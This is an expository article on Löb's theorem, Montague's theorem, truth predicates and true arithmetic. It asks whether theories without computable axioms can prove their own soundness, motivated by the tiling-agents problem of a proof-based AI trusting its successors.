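# Can theories without computable axioms verify their own soundness? True arithmetic, the omega-rule and oracle agents

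## Why can a theory with a computable list of axioms not certify its own soundness?

A formal theory is a set of sentences in an exactly specified language that contains every logical consequence of its members. In practice, mathematicians write down some axioms and take whatever follows from them. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Anyone who relies on a theory assumes that it is sound, but the theories in everyday use cannot prove their own soundness. Kurt Gödel claimed in 1931 that no such theory, if it is consistent, proves even its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955, that such a theory proves "if A is provable, then A" only for those sentences A that it already proves. Logicians usually state both results for theories whose axioms a computer can list, which leaves open whether a theory without such a list could prove its own consistency or soundness.

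The limit became relevant to artificial intelligence when researchers began to model programs that act only on what they can prove. Such a program may have to decide whether to hand its work to a successor that reasons the same way. To approve the successor, it needs some assurance that what the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that assurance.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

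The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication, together with the logical words, and its variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms fix how addition and multiplication work. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula A(x): if A holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. All of these axioms are true of the natural numbers and logic preserves truth, so PA is sound. This argument is ordinary mathematics *about* PA, but it cannot be carried out *in* PA.

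PA is only about numbers, so the attempt needs a way to turn sentences into numbers. We can give each symbol a number and code a string by using those numbers as exponents of successive primes. A string whose symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 4 then gets the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factoring the code recovers the string. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so we can code proofs the same way. We write ⌜A⌝ for the code of the sentence A.

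A theory is recursively enumerable (r.e.) if a computer program, given unlimited time, can list all its members. PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can list them one after another, and it can list the theorems too by working through every possible proof. For an r.e. theory T, a program can check whether the number y codes a proof of the sentence with code x, and a formula Prf_T(y, x) of arithmetic expresses that it does. The provability predicate Prov_T(x) is the formula "there is a y such that Prf_T(y, x)".

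Logicians classify sentences by their unbounded quantifiers, which range over all the numbers. "Program p halts" means that there is a step t at which p stops, and a finite computation can check this for any given t. A sentence of this form, with one block of "there is" followed by something checkable, is Sigma_1. "Program p never halts" is Pi_1, since it claims something checkable for all t. "Program p halts on every input" is Pi_2 because it has two blocks, "for every input there is a step", and its negation is Sigma_2. In general, Sigma_n and Pi_n sentences have n alternating blocks, starting with "there is" for Sigma_n and "for all" for Pi_n.

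Provability in T is Sigma_1, because a search through all proofs halts if it finds the right one. The consistency of T, written Con(T), is the Pi_1 statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, or equivalently that a program searching for such a proof never halts. If a program halts after 5,000 steps, those steps can be written out as a proof in PA, and so PA proves every true Sigma_1 sentence. This does not work for Pi_1 sentences, because no finite check is enough. A theory is Sigma_n-sound if it proves no false Sigma_n sentence.

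### Löb's theorem, line by line

Fix an r.e. theory T that includes PA, and abbreviate Prov_T(⌜A⌝) as □A. The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

Löb arrived at these conditions by simplifying a set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939. D1 holds because a proof of A has some code n, and checking that n codes a proof is a finite computation that T can reproduce. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 proved inside T, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail according to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*. Löb's theorem applies to any predicate that satisfies the three conditions, even one that does not express provability.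 One example is "x codes a sentence", as readers show in an exercise in that chapter.

One more tool is the diagonal lemma: for any formula F(x) there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ F(⌜S⌝). This is how arithmetic obtains sentences that refer to themselves. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Is it provable? Löb's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, was yes, as a special case of something more general:

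**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Suppose that T proves □A → A. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "Prov_T(x) → A" gives a sentence S that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T.

1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □S → □(□S → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 3 by D2 again.
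5. □S → □□S, which is D3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → A, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. S, from line 7 and line 1 read from right to left.
9. □S, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines don't use the supposition, so for every A and its corresponding S, T proves □S → □A. Line 7 uses the supposition to remove the box from A. If "true" replaced "provable" throughout, the argument would be Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim.

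Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence Con(T), which is ¬□(0 = 1), is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

A proof of Con(T) in T would give a doubter no reason for confidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Consistency is also much weaker than soundness. For example, adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a theory that is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but proves its own inconsistency. This theory is not Sigma_1-sound, because its new axiom is a false sentence of the form "there is a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1".

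The argument also applies outside arithmetic. Philosophers and game theorists usually formalise knowledge and belief with conditions of the same form as D1 to D3, so that an agent knows the logical truths, knows what follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these standard logics become inconsistent once their language can form self-referring sentences. Logics of knowledge assume that what is known is true, or □A → A for every A. The usual logic of belief assumes only the instance □⊥ → ⊥, that nobody believes a contradiction, but this instance is enough for Gödel's theorem to apply.

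### Four things that "T verifies itself" can mean

The phrase covers claims of quite different strength, and a theory may satisfy one and fail another.

- *External soundness*: every theorem of T is true. This is a fact about T, established (if at all) by reasoning from outside it.
- *Provable consistency*: T proves Con(T).
- *Local reflection*: for each sentence A, T proves "if T proves A, then A". These are infinitely many separate theorems.
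- *Uniform reflection*: for each formula A(x), T proves the single sentence "for every x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)", where the inner A(x) has the numeral for x filled in.

Uniform reflection implies local reflection, since a sentence is a formula in which x does not occur free. Local reflection implies provable consistency, as the case where A is 0 = 1 shows. For an r.e. theory T that includes PA, the reverse implications hold trivially, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem each of the three properties holds only when T is inconsistent, and then all three hold.

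The differences between consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection show up when one theory proves things about another. PA + Con(PA), which is PA with its own consistency as an extra axiom, proves that PA is consistent. Suppose it also proved local reflection for PA. One instance is "if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)". Since Con(PA) is an axiom, it would follow that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA). But that is equivalent to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which PA + Con(PA) cannot prove. So consistency does not imply local reflection. Local reflection does not imply uniform reflection either. The full proof takes more machinery, but roughly, any proof is finite and uses only finitely many instances of local reflection, whereas uniform reflection covers all numbers at once.

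External soundness neither implies the other three nor follows from them. PA is sound but proves none of the three about itself, while an inconsistent theory proves all of them but is unsound. No externally sound r.e. theory that includes PA proves even the weakest of the three about itself.

T can have reflection as a rule of inference for single sentences, even though it cannot have it as a theorem. If T is Sigma_1-sound and proves □A, then □A is true because it is a Sigma_1 sentence, so T proves A. The rule fails for general statements, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains with an example. Let A(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Reasoning inside T, take any g. If g codes no such proof, a finite computation confirms this, so T proves A(g). If g does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including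 A(g). Hence T proves "for every g, T proves A(g)". A rule that let T infer "for every g, A(g)" from this would let T prove its own consistency. So T can prove that it proves every case of a general statement without proving the statement itself, and the same gap appears whenever an agent has to reason about more cases than it can list.

### The agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, turned Löb's theorem into a problem about self-modifying machines. Their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* calls an agent "tiling" if its way of deciding leads it to approve building agents very like itself, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

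Their simplest agent works as follows. It has a goal and a theory T. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "if someone performs action b, the agent's goal is met". The agent performs b only after it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. Now it considers building a successor with the same goal, the same T and the same rule. It can read the successor's program, and so it can prove:

for every action b, if the successor performs b, then T proves Safe(b).

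To approve the construction it needs a different conclusion:

for every action b, if the successor performs b, then Safe(b).

The agent needs the principle "for every b, if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", which is uniform reflection for the formula Safe. It cannot avoid the quantifier by checking the successor's actions one at a time, because a cleverer successor is built to find actions its maker did not foresee.

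Suppose that T did prove the bridge. As a special case, for any action d, even one that makes the goal impossible to achieve, T would prove "if T proves Safe(d), then Safe(d)". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(d). The Löbian obstacle is that an agent with this kind of trust in its successor could prove every action safe, so its test for action would rule out nothing.

Weaver describes milder versions of the problem. In one, a machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Although the machine knows exactly how the assistant works, it can conclude from the report only □A, that A is provable, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line before it may act on A. In another, the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long for any computer to write out.

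We can repair these cases by letting the machine act on a proof of □A, □□A and so on wherever it may act on a proof of A. But if the machine proves "A or □A", none of these permissions applies, even though A ought to hold either way. A self-referential criterion, which calls an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, is a worse repair. Any action that T proves acceptable is then acceptable by definition. T can prove this implication for every action, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable.

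Weaver's own remedy replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. He adds to an r.e. theory a predicate "is assertible", with axioms that let one pass from A to "A is assertible" but not back, and he drops the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain the new predicate. A further axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. By induction on the lines of a proof, the extended theory then proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its consistency is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. A designer could therefore let a machine act on assertibility without leading it into false arithmetic. The designer would still have to infer truth from assertibility outside the theory, which does not contain that step.

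One objection to the set-up is that no real machine decides by formal proof. Yudkowsky conceded this when he announced the paper, which he called "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He used proofs because of accumulated risk. If a machine rewrites itself many times, even a small independent chance of disaster at each rewrite adds up, whereas a proof from true axioms carries no such chance. He also compared the exercise to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build such a player, but being able to describe it shows that one has understood the game. A critic replied in the comments that the proof-based model was one of a vast number of possible models of a self-improving machine, and so unlikely to be the one that matters. This reply has some force as an argument about research priorities, but it doesn't affect the mathematics. Later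 work has moved on, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

Ignoring the logic and simply giving the agent the trust it lacks leads to the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose the agent must press a button at some time, no matter when. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, that such proofs are trustworthy, and that it can therefore wait until tomorrow. Tomorrow's version reasons in the same way. Each version has a proof that the button will be pressed, but none of them ever presses it.

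### Why chains of trust run out

The standard fallback is to use a theory to certify the soundness of a weaker theory instead of its own. Let S_0 be PA, let S_1 be S_0 plus uniform reflection for S_0, let S_2 be S_1 plus uniform reflection for S_1, and so on. Every theory in the series is r.e. and, since PA is sound, also sound. An agent that uses S_5 can prove whatever it needs about a successor that uses S_4, which can approve one that uses S_3. An agent that uses S_0 cannot approve any successor, because the series contains no weaker theory.

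Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the countdown. Let S_ω be the union of the theories S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on. An agent that uses S_ω can approve a successor with any S_k, but it must choose a particular k, and the countdown from there is finite. We can continue the series beyond S_ω along the ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past the infinite. The countdown still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

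The agents also lose mathematical ability on the way down. A Goodstein sequence, for example, starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also written that way. Each step raises the base by one wherever it appears, then subtracts one from the result, so the first step changes every 2 to a 3 and the second changes every 3 to a 4. The numbers usually become enormous, but every such sequence eventually reaches zero. PA proves this for each particular starting number, and proves that it has such a proof for every one, but it does not prove the general statement. S_1 does, by uniform reflection. If an agent using S_1 hands over to a successor using S_0, the successor cannot justify any plan that depends on the general statement.

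An endless chain of equally strong theories cannot avoid the descent. Suppose T_0 is PA plus uniform reflection for T_1, T_1 is PA plus uniform reflection for T_2, and so on. Raising every index in a T_0 proof by one gives a T_1 proof. This fact is provable in T_0, so for any sentence A that mentions none of the theories, T_0 proves that if T_0 proves A, then T_1 proves A. It also proves that if T_1 proves A, then A. Together, these give T_0 local reflection for itself on all such sentences, including 0 = 1, so T_0 is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

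Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the collapse, which by their own account only partly address the underlying puzzle. In one of them, T_n gets reflection for T_{n+1} only on the condition that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets much stronger than PA. A finite check shows that the condition holds for each particular n, so every link works. But T_0 cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, so the index-raising argument fails. The chain is endless and its theories are consistent. However, T_0 can prove that an unbroken chain would make it inconsistent, so it concludes that the condition fails for some n and thereby proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians assume, this is a false Sigma_1 sentence, so the agent can trust its successors' soundness but its own theory is unsound.

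The other device keeps soundness and replaces the explicit countdown with a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. It adds κ to T, along with the axiom that if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its maker can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The theory remains true whichever number κ stands for, so an outside observer can take κ to be as large as they like and conclude that the agents are safe for that long. The agents themselves cannot prove that κ is greater than zero.

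## Which step of the proof depends on the computable list?

The ten lines of Löb's proof use a formula for provability, the diagonal lemma, and the conditions D1, D2 and D3. No line uses the computable list directly. The list matters only because it guarantees some of these ingredients.

### What the list supplies

The diagonal lemma, which gives line 1, works for any formula F(x), whether or not a computer could decide the property that F expresses. T needs only enough arithmetic to calculate with codes, so a theory with that much arithmetic has self-referring sentences even if its axioms are uncomputable.

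The formula for provability depends more on the computable list. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories* (Chao and Seraji, 2016) calls a theory definable if some formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of its axioms. For a definable theory T, we can write "T proves A" as "there are numbers s and u such that s codes a conjunction of axioms of T, and u codes a proof, in pure logic, of s → A". A computer can check u whatever T is, so only the claim about s can cause difficulty. If a program lists the axioms, that claim is Sigma_1, and so is the whole formula. If no program does, the formula may need more alternating quantifiers, or there may be no formula at all.

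Lines 2 and 9 use D1. Salehi (2019), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, traces D1 to two facts: for an r.e. theory, □A is Sigma_1, and PA proves every true Sigma_1 sentence. The argument doesn't depend on the strength of T. For example, if ZF proves A, then PA alone can prove that ZF proves A. But the argument fails without a computable list of axioms. □A is still true whenever T proves A, but it may be Sigma_2 or higher, and PA does not prove every true Sigma_2 sentence. T may therefore need axioms or rules beyond those of PA to prove □A.

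D3, which gives line 5, fails to carry over for the same reason. According to Salehi, all existing proofs of D3 establish the more general result that T proves σ → □σ for every Sigma_1 sentence σ. D3 is the case where σ is □A. When □A is not Sigma_1, the general result does not apply.

D2, by contrast, does not depend on the computable list. We can join two proofs whatever the axioms are, and PA can carry out this reasoning for every definable theory. Infinitely long proofs need a separate check because we cannot code and join them as finite strings, but the idea of combining two proofs is the same.

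### Two ways out

Therefore, a consistent theory that includes PA and has finite proofs can prove its own consistency only if some condition other than D2 or the diagonal lemma fails. This leaves two possibilities.

For some theories T, no formula in the language of T defines the theorems of T. The language of T then has no sentences that express "T is consistent" or "T is sound" in the usual form, so T can neither prove nor fail to prove them. Almost all theories are like this, because there are uncountably many theories but only countably many formulas. The best-known example is true arithmetic, since Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

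A formula □ may define the theorems of T without satisfying D1 or D3 in T. If D1 fails, T proves some sentence A without proving □A. This happens in some theories that revise their theorems. If D3 fails, there is a sentence A for which T does not prove □A → □□A.

An uncomputable axiom set does not guarantee either of these. Suppose that provability in T is Sigma_2 and that T proves every true Sigma_2 sentence. Then D1 holds by the same argument as in the Sigma_1 case: if T proves a sentence, the claim that T proves it is a true Sigma_2 sentence, so T proves that claim too. The argument depends on whether T is strong enough for the complexity of its own provability predicate, and adding uncomputably many true axioms raises both the strength and the complexity.

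### Montague's theorem

Löb's proof needs all three conditions because it rules out a proof of something as weak as consistency. A shorter argument is enough to rule out a proof of full local reflection. Richard Montague published it in 1963, in a study of whether one can treat necessity as a property of sentences. The statement below follows Gorbow's *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023).

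**Montague's theorem.** Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let P(x) be a formula in its language. Suppose that

- T proves P(⌜A⌝) → A, for every sentence A (local reflection for P), and
- whenever T proves A, T proves P(⌜A⌝) (D1 for P).

Then T is inconsistent.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "L is not P". Each of these lines is then a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ ¬P(⌜L⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
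2. P(⌜L⌝) → L, by local reflection.
3. P(⌜L⌝) → ¬L, from line 1.
4. ¬P(⌜L⌝), since by lines 2 and 3 P(⌜L⌝) implies both L and ¬L.
5. L, from lines 1 and 4.
6. P(⌜L⌝), from line 5 by D1.
7. A contradiction, from lines 4 and 6.

This is the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") with a weaker assumption in place of truth. Truth would allow the step from A to "A is true" even when A is only a supposition. D1 allows the step only when T has proved A, as it has in line 5.

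The proof uses reflection only for the sentence L, uses D1 once, and does not use D2 or D3. It does not require P to express provability or T to have a computable list of axioms. The arithmetic can be very weak. *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt 2008) states the theorem for Robinson's arithmetic, which has finitely many axioms and no induction. The logic can also be weaker than classical logic, since no step uses the law of excluded middle.

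The proof also doesn't require T's own proofs to be finite. T can be any set of sentences closed under ordinary logic, even if some of them were derived by a rule with infinitely many premises. Adding such a rule gives T more theorems, but it cannot remove any of the seven lines. So no consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic has both D1 and full local reflection for the same predicate, even if it uses infinitary rules.

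Failure of D3 might help a theory prove its own consistency, but not full local reflection, because Montague's proof never uses D3. A consistent theory that expresses its own provability and proves local reflection for it must have theorems that it does not prove to be provable.

### Where D1 has to fail

An earlier result of David Kaplan and Montague, from 1960, shows how little of D1 the argument needs. As Gorbow states it, the result assumes that the theory has local reflection for P and that P holds of every instance of local reflection. It also assumes that if P holds of A and PA proves that A implies B, then P holds of B. These conditions on P require much less than D1, which would make P hold of every theorem.

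The same sentence L gives the contradiction. Lines 3 to 5 derive L using only the equivalence of L with ¬P(⌜L⌝) and the assumption P(⌜L⌝) → L, so PA proves that "P(⌜L⌝) → L" implies L. By assumption P holds of "P(⌜L⌝) → L", so P holds of L. But T also proves L by the same reasoning, and therefore proves that P does not hold of L.

Here P means provability in T. If T is consistent, has full local reflection, and proves that its theorems are closed under the reasoning of PA, then T proves "□L → L" (if T proves L, then L is true), but does not prove that it proves this. An agent using T could trust a successor's proof of L, but could not prove that the successor, also using T, would trust its own successor's proof of L.

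The complexity of L also limits how much reflection Montague's theorem rules out. If provability in T is Sigma_k, then L is equivalent to a Pi_k sentence, since it denies a Sigma_k one. The theorem therefore implies that T cannot have both D1 and reflection for all Pi_k sentences, but it does not rule out reflection for simpler sentences. This makes no difference for an r.e. theory, since Löb's theorem already excludes reflection for 0 = 1. But a theory whose provability is Sigma_5 might still prove that it has no false theorems of some much lower complexity.

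### Attempts to keep both

Philosophers who want a predicate for knowledge or necessity have the same problem as the designer of the agent, and their remedies test whether the theorem can be avoided. The most common response has been to treat "necessarily" as an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, like "not", instead of as a predicate that applies to the sentence's name. The diagonal lemma then does not apply. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that philosophers abandoned the predicate too quickly, partly because only a predicate can formalise a general claim such as "every analytic truth is necessary". There is no such choice for provability, because □A abbreviates a formula about the number that codes A, and the diagonal lemma holds for that formula in any theory that includes basic arithmetic.

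Others weaken D1. Dean's *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic* distinguishes "x is a proof of A" from "there is a proof of A", and argues that the unrestricted rule implicitly relies on an intuitively invalid principle about how the two interact. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) restricts the rule and shows that the resulting system is consistent with PA. These proposals concern which principles to adopt for a notion we have some freedom to shape. We have no such freedom with a formal theory T, because T either proves □A or doesn't.

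Gorbow keeps D1 and changes reflection. His system has separate predicates for knowledge (K) and truth, with the general axiom "whatever is known is true". It also has rules that lead from a proof of A to a proof of "A is true" and back. It lacks the implication "if A is true, then A" for sentences such as L, so one cannot infer L from "L is known" under a supposition, and line 2 of Montague's proof fails. Gorbow proves the system consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, however, the system cannot also prove that everything it proves is known, so K is not provability in the system. An agent using the system would have a general statement of trust about K, but it needs to trust its successor's theorems.

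This solution does not work for a theory with the omega-rule, which draws a conclusion from infinitely many premises. The truth predicate P in Gorbow's system satisfies D1 and D2 and is provably consistent, so it must lack D3. Vann McGee proved in 1985 that a theory with such a predicate is omega-inconsistent if P also holds of "for all x, A(x)" whenever it holds of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. For some formula, the theory then proves every numerical instance and also proves that not every number satisfies the formula. One application of the omega-rule turns this into a contradiction.

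Stern's *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2018) derives McGee's result from Löb's theorem. Let P\*A abbreviate "P holds of A, of PA, of PPA, and so on for every finite number of repetitions", which a single formula can express. Suppose P\*A. Then P holds of PA, PPA, PPPA and so on, so by the quantifier principle P holds of their generalization, which is P\*A. Repeating the step gives PP\*A, PPP\*A and so on, and the omega-rule combines these into P\*A → P\*P\*A, which is D3 for P\*. D1 and D2 carry over from P in a similar way, so Löb's theorem holds for P\*. Since P\*(0 = 1) implies P(0 = 1), a theory that proves the consistency of P would also prove P\*(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and hence 0 = 1. A consistent theory with the omega-rule, D1, D2 and the quantifier principle therefore cannot prove its own consistency, even if it lacks D3.

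### The candidates

The table lists five kinds of theory or agent for which no program produces a complete list of theorems or conclusions. The last column gives a way each might avoid the proof's conclusion, though it may not work.

| Case | Why no program produces the list | Possible way out |
|---|---|---|
| True arithmetic | A list of all truths would settle every question of arithmetic | No formula of its language defines its theorems |
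| True fragments (T_n, for n ≥ 1) | No program can list all the true Pi_n sentences | Provability is Sigma_{n+1}, so D1 or D3 may fail |
| Theories closed under the omega-rule | Some proofs have infinitely many premises | No formula of arithmetic may cover these proofs, or D1 may fail for them |
| Limit-computable theories | The program may withdraw a sentence after accepting it | The theory may contain a sentence without proving that it does, so D1 may fail |
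| Agents with oracles | Some of the agent's conclusions rest on uncomputable answers | The oracle may not answer questions about agents that use it |

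## Does true arithmetic contain its own soundness?

True arithmetic, or TA, is the set of all sentences in the language of arithmetic that are true of the natural numbers. It is a theory, because whatever follows logically from true sentences is true. It is sound by definition. It is also complete, because for every sentence A, either A or ¬A is true and so belongs to TA. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) points out that people who have just learned Gödel's first incompleteness theorem often raise TA as a counterexample. It is not one, because the theorem covers only r.e. theories and TA is not r.e. If a program could list TA, we could find out whether any given program p halts by waiting for "p halts" or "p never halts" to appear in the list, since one of them would have to. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can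 solve this problem for every p.

An agent that reasoned with TA would therefore never prove anything false about numbers. To trust another such agent, it would also need TA to contain some statement of TA's soundness.

### No formula of arithmetic defines truth

Such a statement needs a formula that is true of exactly the codes of TA's members. Tarski's theorem rules this out.

**Tarski's theorem.** No formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic.

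Suppose a formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic defined arithmetical truth. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). PA is sound, so this equivalence is true. If L is true, then True(⌜L⌝) is false, and the formula fails for a true sentence. If L is false, then True(⌜L⌝) is true, and the formula holds for a false sentence. Either way, the formula does not define truth.

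Salehi proves a more precise version: a sound theory T that includes PA and has a Sigma_n definition omits some true Pi_n sentence. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "T does not prove G". Provability in T is Sigma_n, so G is equivalent to a Pi_n sentence. If G were false, T would prove it, and T would not be sound. So G is true, and T does not prove it. For n = 1 this is Gödel's first theorem for r.e. theories. If TA were definable, its definition would be Sigma_n for some n, and TA would omit a true sentence, which is impossible.

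Some complete theories that include PA are definable in arithmetic, but they all have false theorems. Salehi and Seraji recall that TA is the only omega-consistent complete theory that includes PA, so each of the others proves every numerical instance of some formula and also proves that the formula fails for some number.

The language of TA therefore has no sentence that expresses "TA is consistent" or "TA is sound" in the usual form, although TA decides every sentence in that language. A substitute formula P that imitates truth would not help, because by Montague's theorem either P would fail to hold of some true sentence or "if P holds of A, then A" would be false for some sentence A.

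### What true arithmetic contains about other theories

TA does contain uniform reflection for every sound theory T that is definable in arithmetic. For each formula A(x), the sentence "for every x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)" is in the language of arithmetic and is true because T is sound, so TA contains it. This covers PA, each theory S_k in the series that starts from PA and repeatedly adds uniform reflection, and their union S_ω. If a definable theory U proves a false sentence A, TA contains "U proves A, and A is false". Among successors with definable theories, an agent that reasoned with TA could therefore approve the sound ones and reject the unsound ones.

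A successor that uses TA is a harder case. If Safe(b) is a formula of arithmetic, then TA proves Safe(b) exactly when Safe(b) is true, so the principle that the agent needs for this one formula becomes "for every b, if Safe(b), then Safe(b)", which is a logical truth. But Safe(b) has to describe what happens after b, and this may depend on what the successor does next. A successor that can look up any sentence in TA may behave in a way that no formula of arithmetic describes. In that case Safe(b) is not a sentence of arithmetic, and TA neither proves nor refutes it.

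Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that every true sentence of arithmetic follows from PA if we repeatedly add uniform reflection along a suitable ordinal. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) gives two new proofs and reports that Feferman's construction needs at most ω^(ω^(ω+1)) repetitions. This seems to let us reach all of TA from PA by trusting only theories we have already accepted.

The result depends on how we describe the theories along the way. A computer works from a program that lists the axioms, and two programs may list the same axioms even when PA cannot prove that they do. Feferman used Turing's technique of encoding the truth of a sentence in the choice of program. For a one-step version, let "B(x) for every x" be a true Pi_1 sentence, and let U be the theory given by a program that lists the axioms of PA while checking B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, and adds 0 = 1 if it finds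 a counterexample. There is no counterexample, so U has exactly the axioms of PA. But PA proves that a counterexample would make U inconsistent, so PA together with "U is consistent" proves that B(x) holds for every x.

Anyone who infers U's consistency from PA's must already know that U is PA, and therefore that B never fails. Feferman also showed that some systematic ways of choosing the descriptions yield every truth of arithmetic. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no formula of the form "there is a set of numbers such that ..." defines such a choice, even though these formulas go far beyond arithmetic. Feferman stressed that the result therefore has limited value for gaining knowledge.

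### Adding a truth predicate

Since arithmetic lacks a formula for truth, we can add one. Let Tr(x) be a new symbol, meant to hold of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. Its axioms follow the way that we build sentences:

- an equation is true if its two sides have the same value;
- ¬A is true if A is not true;
- "A and B" is true if both A and B are true;
- "for all x, A(x)" is true if A(n) is true for every number n.

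Let TA⁺ be the set of all sentences of the enlarged language that are true when Tr has its intended meaning. In this language, "x is a theorem of TA" is expressed by Tr(x). TA⁺ contains "0 = 1 is not true" and, for each arithmetical formula A(x), the sentence "for every x, if Tr holds of A(x), then A(x)". It also contains the single sentence "whatever follows by logic from true sentences is true". So TA⁺ proves that TA is consistent and proves both forms of reflection for it.

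One statement of soundness is empty for TA, because "every theorem of TA is true" means "for every x, if Tr(x), then Tr(x)". The substantive parts are the axioms that tie Tr to what sentences mean and the claim that logic preserves truth.

Nobody can list TA⁺ either, so we still have to ask how much a reasoner must assume to use such a predicate. Adding the axioms for Tr above to PA is not enough to prove that every theorem of PA is true. Each axiom handles one logical step, but a proof can have any number of steps, so the argument needs induction on the length of proofs, applied to formulas that contain Tr. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) finds that a small amount of induction is enough. With induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have an upper limit, the theory proves new sentences of arithmetic, including the consistency of PA. *Local collection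 scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) records that this theory is exactly as strong as the truth axioms plus the sentence "every theorem of PA is true". It also reports that the truth axioms yield the same amount of induction if one adds the principle that propositional logic preserves truth. These theories have computable axioms, so an r.e. theory can prove in a single sentence that PA is sound, provided that its language is richer than PA's.

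The enlarged theory TA⁺ has the same problem as TA. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L⁺ equivalent to "Tr does not hold of L⁺". Tr holds only of arithmetical sentences, and L⁺ is not one, so L⁺ is true and belongs to TA⁺. So Tr does not hold of every theorem of TA⁺, and D1 fails for Tr. No other formula of the enlarged language defines the set of theorems of TA⁺ either, because Tarski's proof works unchanged for that language.

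We can add a second predicate for truth in the language of TA⁺, then a third, and so on. Each theory in this sequence contains the statement that the earlier ones are sound, but cannot express its own soundness. An agent at the fifth level could vouch for a successor at the fourth, which could vouch for one at the third, and so on until the levels run out. It is also hard to use a single truth predicate for the whole language that contains it, because McGee's omega-inconsistency theorem limits the truth principles such a predicate can obey.

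### The fragments T_n

The language of arithmetic cannot define TA, because TA includes truths of every complexity, but it can define each fragment T_n, which is PA together with all true Pi_n sentences. T_0 is PA. T_1 contains "p never halts" for every program p that never halts, and since consistency is a Pi_1 claim, it also contains Con(U) for every consistent r.e. theory U. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to a Pi_n sentence for some n, so the theories T_n together make up TA.

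For each n ≥ 1, a formula True_n(x) defines truth for Pi_n sentences. It begins with the same n blocks of quantifiers as the sentences it describes and ends with a finite check, so it is itself Pi_n. Tarski's argument does not rule out this formula, because the sentence L equivalent to ¬True_n(⌜L⌝) is Sigma_n, and True_n only has to be correct about Pi_n sentences.

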